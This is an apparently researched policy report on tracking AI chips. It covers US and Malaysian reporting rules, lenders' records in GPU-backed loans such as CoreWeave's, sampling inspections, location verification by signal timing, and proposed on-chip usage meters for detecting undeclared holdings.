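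A government that wanted cloud companies to report would probably have to show early that it was willing to fine them. US law, for example, requires banks to report large cash transactions, but according to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the requirement from 1972 to 1985 and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply across the industry, though customers also became more evasive.

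### The US attempt, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 included versions of both duties. It directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power. This requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Cloud companies were to report foreign customers that trained very large models, under a separate law on emergency economic powers.

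The second duty did not cover American customers. An American developer had to report its own large training runs, but its cloud provider did not have to report them, and Heim and colleagues noted that the order set out no way to verify developers' reports. They therefore recommended extending customer checks to domestic developers. They also wanted spot checks on the providers' declarations of their own clusters, and suggested a chip registry as another way to keep providers honest.

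BIS began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning very capable models. The same month, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer, a much broader group than the developers of large models.

In September 2024 BIS proposed making the cluster reports routine (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October if they were acquiring or building a large enough cluster, conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company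 would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters after its last notification.

A cluster counted if it had a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training and its machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second. The executive order had set the networking figure at 100. At the H100's 8-bit speed, the computing threshold converts to

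10^20 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 50,500 H100s

The proposal did not say which number format to use. At the H100's 16-bit speed, which is half its 8-bit speed, the answer is about 101,000 chips. The lower figure, from the 8-bit speed, fits the words "theoretical maximum" better, but developers at the time did most of their training in 16-bit formats, so a company could have argued for the higher one.

Even 50,500 H100s would have cost about $1.7 billion at the 2022 release price and needed about 74 megawatts at CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per chip. That is 67 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The cluster threshold applied to each cluster separately, so a company with ten unconnected clusters of 40,000 H100s could have held 400,000 chips without having to report them.

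The proposal required BIS to ask about the training of models, the protection of their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the results of safety tests, and other risks to safety or national security. It did not require questions about the number of chips or their location, even though the executive order called for reports of location and total computing power. BIS could still ask about other topics, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini, judging partly from the January survey, expected it to ask who owned clusters and how much hardware they contained.

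More importantly for catching under-reporting, the cluster report was the holder's own declaration, and the proposed rule did not require a supplier, landlord or customer to confirm it. A company that left out a cluster would have broken the law, but BIS would have needed another source to find out.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and BIS appears never to have issued a final rule. The January 2024 survey may therefore have been the only time the government collected this information under the order.

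The Defense Production Act remained in force after the order was revoked, so a later administration could again try to require reports under it. But Heim and colleagues doubted that the act was enough for a permanent scheme. It lets the government require information for studies of industry, and in their view this falls short of continuous, verifiable reporting. They expected Congress would have to pass new legislation.

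### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia is planning something similar for a different purpose. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced plans for a law that would make data centres disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, they would also have to disclose their locations, operators and hyperscale customers. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are operating, and the government wants to monitor them throughout their lives, not only at approval.

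The minister's reason was that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad. Six days later the minister, Johari, was more cautious. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that Johari had not yet seen documents showing that tenants had traded the chips, and that investigators would check shipping manifests with the customs department.

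The plan soon became narrower. Johari told a Malaysian newspaper that the duty would apply only to GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). This limit makes sense if the aim is to stop smuggling, since smugglers want those chips. But it makes the reports less useful for measuring the country's total computing power, because they would omit other accelerators, such as Chinese ones. It also gives a dishonest operator another way to hide a controlled chip, by describing it as an exempt model.

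Malaysia's Digital Ministry is drafting the Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill and expects to present it to parliament in 2027, if the government approves. The February deadline for US licences will probably make operators identify their Chinese customers before Malaysian law requires them to report those customers to the government. In late November the trade ministry said it did not yet have details of operators' customers in China, but was gathering customer information.

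A count of imports would not show whether chips were later shipped out, which was the practice that worried the minister. If a tenant imported 1,000 GPUs in March and shipped them out in May, an accurate import report would still list 1,000. To detect the missing chips, the authorities would need regular inventories, preferably with serial numbers. Tom's Hardware notes that the minister did not say whether operators would have to disclose models and serial numbers, or whether there would be inspections. Electricity use could hint at whether the chips are still there. The government also plans to charge data centres for power they reserve but do not use, which would make it more expensive to keep an empty hall as cover.

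Malaysian minister Johari also wants the United States to tell Malaysia which companies intend to bring in GPUs. He has urged Nvidia to be open about its buyers, according to Lowyat.NET's *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners* (2026). The authorities could then compare sellers' records with operators' inventories.

### What a landlord can see

Colocation is the weak point in the case for operator reports. Malaysia's trade ministry, for example, describes Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, as a tenant that brought its own servers and AI chips into a data centre. If the new law requires operators to report only the GPUs they import themselves, an operator with such a tenant could truthfully report none.

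Colocation operators may also have limited knowledge of who ultimately uses the chips, according to Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted by The Straits Times. If the tenant is a cloud company that rents to another cloud company, the operator is at least two contracts away from the firm training a model.

But a landlord can still report that the tenant exists and how much power it has contracted for. This would expose a tenant that had failed to declare an entire site. The authority could then require the tenant, which knows its chips and customers, to report the rest. A law could also require landlords to make an up-to-date inventory a condition of the lease, although the landlord would only be relaying the tenant's claims unless it checked the racks.

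The EU already collects part of this information for environmental reasons. As Heim and colleagues describe, its rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their installed power and energy consumption. At 1,472 watts per GPU, 500 kilowatts is enough for about 340 H100s, so even quite small AI sites should meet the threshold. These reports do not include chip counts, but they suggest that it is practical to ask operators of this size for regular figures.

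### Confidential customers

Most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their customers, according to Tan. Many cloud companies also sell privacy as part of the service, and some offer "confidential computing", which uses hardware to stop even the provider from reading a customer's data.

None of this hides the number of chips from the provider, which needs that number to bill the customer. A legal duty to report should generally take priority over a private contract, and the privacy policies that Heim and colleagues examined already allow providers to share records when the law requires it. They add that European data protection law mainly protects individuals, and the customers in question are large companies. A developer's chip count is still a commercial secret that needs protection, since a competitor could learn a lot from it. The 2024 BIS proposal would have treated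 all submissions as confidential under the Defense Production Act, and Tan suggests that Malaysia set up a secure reporting system before anything else.

Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle while no law requires operators to report. If a chip supplier asks a Malaysian operator for its customers' details under the November 2026 US rule, the operator may have to choose between breaking a contract and losing its next delivery. A clear reporting duty in Malaysian law would at least give the operator a legal reason to disclose, though perhaps only to its own government.

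### Customers that split their orders

Large customers often rent from several providers for ordinary business reasons. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer at Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. A customer could also split its rentals among providers to stay under a reporting threshold, just as bank customers split cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit.

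Heim and colleagues reply that splitting the largest training runs across providers is impractical. Each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times as much computation as the one before. If the government sets its threshold just above the current generation, a developer of the next one would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. Few providers have that much capacity, and training works best on chips that are close together with very fast connections. Heim and colleagues also advise providers to record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total computation used, so that a customer cannot escape notice by training part of a model with one provider and then moving to another.

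This reply depends heavily on the threshold being high. At 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, a company that wanted 7,000 H100s could rent 700 from each of ten unconnected operators, and none of them would have a customer above the threshold. Dozens of neoclouds could supply 700 chips each. The arrangement would be bad for training a large model but fine for running copies of a finished one, since each copy can fit on one server or a few.

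Providers could look for split orders by comparing customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. They note that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, although the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to be a problem. It would be simpler for every provider to report to the same authority, which could add up the orders. This would work only if providers reported customers well below the size the authority is looking for and all identified the same customer in the same way.

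## The case for reports from lenders, lessors and insurers

Many owners of AI chips borrow to buy them, and a lender that accepts chips as security needs to know they exist. CoreWeave had $46.7 billion of property and equipment in mid-2026, most of it GPUs, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026), and its net interest expense for one quarter was $640 million. Some of its lenders receive serial numbers and monthly reports, and can visit the data centres.

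Proposals for tracking chips, such as those from Convergence Analysis and from Heim and colleagues, focus on sellers and cloud companies. The case for requiring lenders to report therefore has to rest mainly on loan contracts and on the export-control duties that banks already have.

### How owners pay for chips

CoreWeave has borrowed against its chips since at least 2023, when it raised $2.3 billion, as Hu reported in *CoreWeave raises $2.3 billion in debt collateralized by Nvidia chips*. Its loans have since become larger and more frequent. In March 2026 CoreWeave put its equity and debt commitments over the previous 12 months at about $28 billion. These are three of its loans from 2026:

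| Date | Amount | Customer contracts behind the loan |
|---|---|---|
| March | up to $8.5 billion | reportedly Meta's |
| May | up to $3.1 billion | two contracts, customers' names withheld |
| August | $2.6 billion | reportedly those of Anthropic, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading |

The reported names come from Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) and The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

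The May loan is the best documented, because CoreWeave filed the contract with the US securities regulator, the SEC. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) sets up the loan as follows:

1. A new subsidiary, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, owns the servers for the two customer contracts and does no other business.
2. As servers arrive at the data centres, the subsidiary borrows up to 71.42% of what they cost to buy and install, plus fees.
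3. The customers pay the subsidiary, through accounts that the lenders can take control of. The subsidiary has to cover its running costs and loan payments before it passes money up to CoreWeave.
4. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders have first claim on nearly everything it owns.

CoreWeave also guarantees the debt, which is due in November 2031, according to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Fully drawn, the loan would help pay for about $4.3 billion of equipment and installation (3.1 ÷ 0.7142).

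A company can also lease chips from a finance company, which still owns them. Nvidia has announced a $500 billion arrangement of this kind with Apollo, KKR, Brookfield, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and other investors, described in Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing*. The lessor gets the chips back when the lease ends, so it loses money if they have fallen in value. According to BCR Publishing's *Nvidia and Wall Street target US$500bn chip-backed finance market*, Nvidia might support the leftover value of an individual investment by up to 25%.

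**Securities.** The owner of a data centre can pool the rent it expects from tenants and sell investors a claim on it. Bird & Bird's *GPU-Based Financing in the Global Data Center Market* describes this as a common way to refinance the buildings, and says some newer structures also include the GPUs. An investor in such a security probably sees only summary figures, so the firm that collects the payments for the investors would be better placed to report.

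Companies often do this borrowing through separate legal entities. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Financing and Litigation Risks* estimates that such entities have moved more than $120 billion of data-centre spending off companies' balance sheets in under two years. A reader of a company's accounts could easily miss the chips, but the lender knows which company is behind the entity because it has to judge whether the loan is safe.

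### What CoreWeave's lenders learn

The lenders start collecting evidence before they pay. For every draw after the first, the subsidiary must give them purchase orders for the new equipment. It must also hold legal title to nearly all of the equipment, or give the lenders first claim on it if another party holds title under a tax arrangement. The equipment must be at or near the data centre in time to go into a hall that already has power and insurance.

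After that, the agreement requires:

- the serial numbers of the racks, within 60 days of each draw
- a construction and installation report every month
- an operating report every quarter
- access for the lenders' representatives to inspect the sites and the financial records, with one visit a year at the subsidiary's expense

The subsidiary has to supply serial numbers for racks, but for individual GPUs it only has to make reasonable efforts to pass on a list if it receives one. A rack can contain 72 chips, and its serial number stays the same if someone removes half of them.

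The lenders can also check the equipment against the money it earns. They receive account statements and a monthly breakdown of payments, and the subsidiary can make one kind of payment to CoreWeave only if it has billed customers for a minimum share of its servers. If a large number of servers were missing, the lenders should therefore see a shortfall in revenue, even if nobody visits the building.

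The public copy of the agreement redacts the customers and the sites, but the lenders have a claim on the contracts and need to know who is paying. An amendment to a different CoreWeave loan, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, names OpenAI as the customer in a contract dated 7 March 2025 and links that contract to a particular set of Dell GPU servers.

A lender can have the rack numbers, the address and the direct customer's name in one file, which is more than a server maker or a landlord usually has. But if that customer rents the chips out again, the lender may not know who is using them.

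A government would not need a report from every bank. The May agreement's cover lists thirteen banks as arrangers or bookrunners, but most of the subsidiary's information goes to one of them, Morgan Stanley, which distributes it to the lenders. If only Morgan Stanley reported, the authority would not receive thirteen reports on the same chips.

Confidentiality should not be much of an obstacle either. The agreement lets lenders disclose information when the law or a regulator requires it, and it explicitly mentions routine regulatory reporting. For some other legal demands, lenders must first warn CoreWeave where practicable, so that it can ask a court for protection. That warning would be awkward in a secret investigation, but it hardly matters for a regular, expected report.

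CoreWeave left the forms for the monthly and quarterly reports out of its public filing, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reports include a count of GPUs. The SEC can ask CoreWeave for the forms. A government considering this duty could start with that request, since lenders could forward an existing count much more easily than they could produce a new one.

### Why a lender has its own reason to check

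A company that wants to hide chips from the authorities still has an incentive to report all of them to its bank, because it can borrow more against a larger holding. Suppose the invented cloud company with 5,000 H100s wants to borrow against them on CoreWeave's terms. At the 2022 price of $34,000 each, the chips cost $170 million, so it can borrow about $121 million. If it tells the bank that it has only 3,800, the figure it declared to the registry, it can borrow about $92 million, which is $29 million less.

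If the borrower tells the bank the truth, the bank has a document listing 1,200 more chips than the registry does. The borrower might instead exaggerate to the bank, in which case the gap would be a sign of fraud against the lender. The authority would have reason to investigate in either case.

The lender has a reason to catch exaggeration and to stop the borrower from selling the chips, because they are collateral for its loan. Under the May agreement, CoreWeave's subsidiary may dispose of worn-out or surplus equipment, but not GPU servers. A registry should therefore show no transfers of those servers until the loan is repaid, with a few exceptions such as transfers within the borrowing group. If one of the servers appeared under another company's name, the lender would want to know as much as the government would.

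This incentive is weaker for smaller losses. On the day the bank in the example made its loan, 1,429 of the 5,000 chips could have gone missing before the purchase price of the rest fell below the loan amount. That is nearly twice the threshold of about 760 H100s in the November 2026 US rule. The bank would worry sooner than that, because used chips might sell for much less than they cost, but a shortage that matters to an export-control agency may not matter much to a bank.

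The May agreement shows the difference in scale. It requires CoreWeave's subsidiary to notify the lenders promptly of any damage or loss, including theft, that costs it more than $80 million. At the 2022 price, that is about 2,350 H100s, or three times the US threshold. Other clauses might require it to report smaller losses, but the $80 million figure suggests how large a loss has to be before the lenders want to know immediately.

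A lender also cares more about being paid than about where the chips are. In August, CoreWeave quoted an executive as saying that lenders were now comfortable with shorter customer contracts, and the loan allows CoreWeave to find new customers when those contracts end. If a borrower sold its chips at a high price in China and used the money to repay the loan early, the lender would lose nothing and might collect a fee, and the reports would stop because the debt had been repaid.

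A lender also has no reason of its own to look for chips outside its loan. The May agreement covers equipment that the subsidiary bought with the lenders' money. That equipment would be worth about $4.3 billion, while CoreWeave as a whole has $46.7 billion of property and equipment. Other lenders have claims on other subsidiaries, so an authority would have to add up all their reports.

A lender that notices something odd might prefer to keep quiet. If it reports a profitable client, it could lose the client's next loan, and an investigation could cause a default on the current one. Lenders have a financial interest in collecting good information about their clients, but governments will get that information only if lenders have a legal duty to report it, with penalties for failing to.

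### Lessors and insurers

A lessor has a stronger interest than a lender in each machine, because it owns the machines and expects them back. It probably needs a list of the machines it leased and where the lessee installed them. Its report could be very useful if the law treated the company running the chips as the holder. If the law treated the owner as the holder instead, the lessor would be declaring its own chips, and the authority would want a second report from the lessee.

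An insurer mainly knows the holding's value and address. The May agreement makes insurance a condition of the loan, and the subsidiary has to tell its insurers to pay any claim into an account pledged to the lenders. The filing omits the detailed insurance terms. A policy on a data centre would normally state the value insured, and an authority could divide that by the price of a server to estimate the number of chips. The estimate would be rough, because the same policy might cover networking equipment and cooling, and some chips might be insured for less than they cost.

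Insurers could be more useful when chips disappear. A company that has sold its chips illegally might tell the registry that they were stolen or destroyed in a fire. If the chips were insured but the company never filed a claim, an authority could ask why. If it did file a claim, the insurer would have had good reason to investigate before paying. But a large company can choose to bear its own losses, and a smuggler can go without insurance.

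### What public filings already reveal

Lenders already put part of this information on a public register. In the United States, loans secured on movable property are governed by Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial laws that the states have adopted. To protect its claim to the collateral from the borrower's other creditors, a lender generally files a short notice called a UCC-1 financing statement, which names the borrower and the lender and indicates the collateral. Lenders have a strong reason to file, because a lender that doesn't could lose its priority if the borrower goes bankrupt.

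The public notice does not have to specify the number or type of assets used as collateral, so a lender with a claim on 50,000 GPUs can file one that doesn't mention GPUs. Lowenstein Sandler (2025) explains that even the underlying security agreement can describe collateral by category, such as all of a borrower's present and future equipment. The notice can be less specific than that and refer only to "all assets".

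The notice does not have to give the chips' location either. Lenders file where the borrower is located, typically the state in which it is organised (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025; King & Spalding). CoreWeave's subsidiary is a Delaware company, so the notice belongs in Delaware even if the chips are in Texas. This rule saves lenders from filing again whenever equipment crosses a state line, but it makes the register a poor guide to where data centres are.

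The register is still useful for finding lenders. If a cloud company declared no chips, an authority could search under its name, find a bank with a claim on its equipment and ask the bank for the equipment list. The authority would also need the names of the company's subsidiaries, since the borrower may be an obscure one like CoreWeave Financing DDTL V.

A state could make the register much more informative by requiring notices for large chip loans to include the chips' model, number and location. If lenders object to publishing their clients' holdings, they could send those details to the authority privately.

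### Duties that banks already have

US export law already applies to finance. *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (October 2024) explains that General Prohibition 10 bars anyone, in any country, from financing or servicing a product covered by US export law while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. As with suppliers, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of a violation, and a bank cannot avoid it by deliberately ignoring the facts.

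BIS recommends that banks check new customers against its restricted-party lists and recheck them regularly. It also recommends reviewing past transactions for warning signs, such as a customer that will not identify its end users or owners, or a payment that suddenly arrives through a different country. A bank that cannot explain a warning sign should refrain from further transactions with the parties involved.

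Davis Polk's *BIS guidance expands export control compliance expectations for financial institutions* notes that the guidance implied significantly broader obligations for banks, even though BIS adopted no new regulation.

BIS accepts in its guidance that banks usually know less than exporters about what is being shipped. It does not expect banks to examine every transaction before it goes through, though it recommends immediate checks against some lists for cross-border payments likely to involve exports. Those limited expectations make sense for a bank that sees only a payment between two companies. But a bank that lends against chips has the purchase order and a list of racks, so it could reasonably be held to a higher standard.

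A bank that suspects a violation is expected to send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. FinCEN asks banks to put the term "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT" in reports about possible evasion of export controls outside Russia and Belarus, so investigators can find them. BIS may then give the bank more information about the client, and the bank may have to end the relationship.

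Suspicious activity reports could help find smugglers, but like the reports on "high-risk" customers in Egan and Heim's scheme, they depend on suspicion and would leave out ordinary borrowers such as CoreWeave. An authority checking declarations would need regular reports, more like those banks make on foreign account holders for tax purposes. The reporting duty would also have to cover investment funds that lend or lease, because the duty to file suspicious activity reports falls mainly on banks and may not cover all such funds.

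The November 2026 rule may lead lenders to collect more information even without a new reporting duty. Katten advises them to investigate export-control risks before they lend, and to add compliance promises to their contracts and treat a breach as a default. It also advises sponsors of securities backed by data centres to consider telling investors about the rule. If lenders follow this advice, a cloud company that secretly rented chips to a restricted company could have to repay its loans early. But the advice protects the lenders' money, and BIS would not automatically receive the information they collect.

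### Chips bought without a chip loan

The main gap is that many owners do not need to pledge their chips to anyone. A company can buy them with cash or with money from ordinary bonds. Those bondholders have a claim on the company as a whole, and the company does not have to give them a list of its chips. Even CoreWeave borrows this way, and its *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026) lists more than $10 billion of unsecured debt and convertible bonds.

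Lenders' reports would probably leave the largest gap at the five hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI computing power. Hyperscalers can buy many chips out of their profits and can borrow without pledging particular machines as security. The reports would be more useful for neoclouds, which have less cash and make up much of the group whose holdings Epoch AI finds hardest to estimate. Lenders' reports would miss a smuggling company whose Chinese customer pays in advance, because it would not need a loan.

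## The case for checking the chips directly

Sellers, cloud companies and lenders all earn money from the firms they would report on, and a smuggler who pays cash can deceive some of them and avoid the rest. Some researchers therefore want owners to declare their chips and outsiders to check the hardware.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how to verify a treaty between countries such as the United States and China. It assumes that the cheater is a government with plenty of money. A report from a bank or a landlord would then be weak evidence, because a government hiding chips could tell the bank or landlord what to write.

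Ansari (2026) makes a similar complaint about national rules in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary scheme all rely on companies' own figures for computing power, and none came with an independent technical way to confirm them. Ansari accepts that the US order showed that reporting by cloud companies is workable, but notes that nobody has tested how accurate the reports are when someone is trying to cheat.

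An outsider could count the chips in the building, have the chips report their own location, read a tamper-resistant record of their use, or measure the electricity they consume.

### Inspecting a data centre

According to Scher and Thiergart, governments could start inspections immediately because a visit needs only permission to enter, not new technology. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras so that nobody could remove a declared chip unnoticed. A visit proves that particular chips were in a building that day, but it provides little evidence about who was using them earlier.

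The inspector can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a fraction *p* of the chips on a list are absent and the inspector looks for *n* of them, chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one absence is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 1% absent and 300 checks, that is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Smaller shares need many more checks:

| Share of listed chips absent | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding an absence |
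|---|---|
| 24% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage of missing chips depends almost not at all on the length of the list. If 1% are missing, an inspector needs about 290 checks to have a 95% chance of finding a missing chip on a list of 5,000, and about 298 on a list of 500,000. But an export-control agency cares about the number of missing chips, not the percentage. The threshold in the November 2026 US rule is 760 H100s. To have a 95% chance of detecting that this many were missing, an inspector would need about 390 checks for a holding of 100,000 and nearly 4,000 for a holding of a million. An owner of 100,000 chips could pass 300 checks and still be missing several hundred.

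The inspector also has to spread the checks around the building. Chips usually leave in whole servers, so opening 38 eight-chip servers should count as 38 checks rather than 304. If 1% of the servers are missing, checking 38 gives only about a 32% chance of noticing. Three hundred chips chosen at random from a hall of 5,000 would be in roughly 240 different servers, which would take much longer to inspect.

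Rehman (2026), a critic who disclaims any legal experience, argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that visits also have to be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. Otherwise the owner can rearrange the evidence before the inspectors arrive. An owner with several sites could also move the same chips from one to the next ahead of the inspectors. A plain count would miss this, but recording each chip's identifier would reveal it because the same number would appear twice.

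The main obstacle to direct checks is a lack of staff. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, considers on-site inspections effective but expensive, and so better suited to high-risk exports than to routine use. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar doubts that the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully make up the shortfall. Exporters could do some of the inspections, or BIS could accredit independent auditors, though no such accreditation exists yet. But an exporter inspecting its own customer has the same commercial interest that made its sales records suspect, and an auditor that the exporter chooses and pays might share that interest.

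### The list behind the sample

Checking a sample of chips can only reveal missing chips if they are on the list the sample is drawn from. The invented cloud company in the registry example should have had 5,000 H100s and declared 3,800. If the inspector chooses serial numbers from the company's own declaration, every chip will be there, whether the inspector checks 300 or all 3,800. The company would pass because the other 1,200 were never on the list.

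If the inspector starts from the suppliers' delivery records and removes chips confirmed as sold or retired, the list has 5,000 chips, of which the company has declared only 76%. Checking eleven at random then gives a 95% chance of picking at least one undeclared chip. The company must either show the inspector that chip, which reveals the undeclared holding, or explain why it hasn't produced it.

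If the company declares serial numbers as well as a total, the registry can find all 1,200 by comparing records, without a visit. A visit is needed when the company ships some chips away but still declares all 5,000. The suppliers' list and the owner's list then match, and only an on-site inspection can show that both are wrong.

An inspector should also sample the chips the company says it no longer has, including the 500 it reported selling and the 100 it reported scrapping. The inspector would ask the buyer to produce each sold chip in the sample. This is slower than checking a certificate, but a shell company posing as the buyer would have no chips to show.

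So direct checking still needs suppliers' records, as Scher and Thiergart accept. They would rather track chips and their supply chain than search for secret data centres, partly because few factories make the chips and many data centres can now work together on one training run. They would first locate the chips, by monitoring factories or checking owners' declarations, and then continue to monitor them. Starting at the factory gives a complete list of new chips but, like a registry, leaves out those already in use. Any of these older chips missing from both the old invoices and the owners' declarations would never be sampled.

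### Chips that report their location

An authority can also check a chip's location remotely by timing its response to a message from a server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip within about 100 × *t* kilometres of the server.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia. If it answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it can be at most 300 kilometres from that server. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

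Checking a chip directly assumes that the right chip is answering. Each chip would sign its answers with a private key, a secret number stored in the hardware. Scher and Thiergart regard that key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could answer from a computer in Johor while the chip was running in Shenzhen.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that a form of location verification needing only new software was feasible and relatively cheap. Avellar includes such checks among the methods that could be ready in about a year.

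Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared location timing with the alternatives. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner (2026) for *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and location timing met all four criteria. Video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and having owners mail in chips for inspection were not secure enough. Avellar is more tolerant of video, even though an owner could stage it or fake it with AI, reasoning that a check can be worth having if it makes cheating more expensive.

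Georgetown's CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. In every scenario, location timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. CSET concludes that the best system would probably rely on timing and add a small number of inspections. Inspectors could then concentrate on chips whose responses were suspicious or missing.

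The method is fairly coarse. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relaying another outlet's account of the Georgetown work, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres in Johor. A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip. The reported location is still Johor if a Chinese company rents the chip remotely, and it hardly changes if the owner sells the chip to the tenant in the next hall.

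A chip's failure to respond is harder to interpret, because the chip may be in a crate, broken, or in a data centre that its owner deliberately keeps offline. Avellar therefore expects the method to reveal little during shipping and storage. An authority would have to decide how long a chip could go without responding before someone went to look for it.

The system would also need a list of the chips that should respond. A smuggled chip that never joined the system does not set off an alarm unless its number is on a list of chips sold, so IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry. A supplier's list would reveal 1,200 unresponsive chips to investigate, whereas a system with only the owner's list would keep confirming the location of the other 3,800 without flagging the missing ones.

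On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking where each chip is and whether it is genuine. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026), the purpose is to let export officials audit the chips. Customers install a program on their servers, and Nvidia says the service combines an inventory with health checks and cryptographic confirmation of the hardware.

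Nvidia says the system covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were Blackwells, that would be about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 2% of the computing power Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2025. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and has not said what happens to a company that refuses. The signed confirmation reportedly works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so it would exclude every H100.

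Nvidia also does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A signed answer could give an auditor much better evidence than a spreadsheet. But the cloud company still runs the software, and Nvidia, which wants to sell that company more chips, decides how strictly to apply the rule.

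### Records of use inside the hardware

A chip could also keep a count of the operations it performs, in a form that its owner could not alter. Ansari describes three ways to build such a meter:

- **Many small blocks on the chip.** Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors and would count down an allowance as the chip worked. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. No single barrier protects them, however, because they are scattered across the chip.
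- **A separate guard processor.** It would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitor everything going in and out. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.
- **The counters that H100s already have.** These are the cheapest option and, in Ansari's assessment, the weakest, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

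None of this is close to ready. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, that would mean 2032 at the earliest and perhaps the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in 2024, when they thought engineers could design and test one version of the guard processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, which would avoid most of the second wait. But in April 2026 Ansari still rated metering as needing research and development, and cited a lack of working prototypes.

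Ansari thinks it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as with nuclear inspectors' safeguards, even if a determined government could break in. That seems reasonable if inspectors sometimes visit, since someone has to look at the enclosure to notice a broken seal.

With trustworthy usage records, a data centre operator could show that its chips spent nearly all their hours on permitted work, leaving too few for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". Inspectors could confirm the records by rerunning part of the work, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted with the code, which Scher and Thiergart admit would be difficult to arrange.

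The accounts depend on an accurate count of the chips. The invented company's 3,800 declared chips can supply 2,736,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the meters show that 2,700,000 of those went to permitted work, leaving 36,000 unexplained. An inspector would probably be satisfied. But the 1,200 undeclared chips could have supplied another 864,000 chip-hours, 24 times the unexplained amount.

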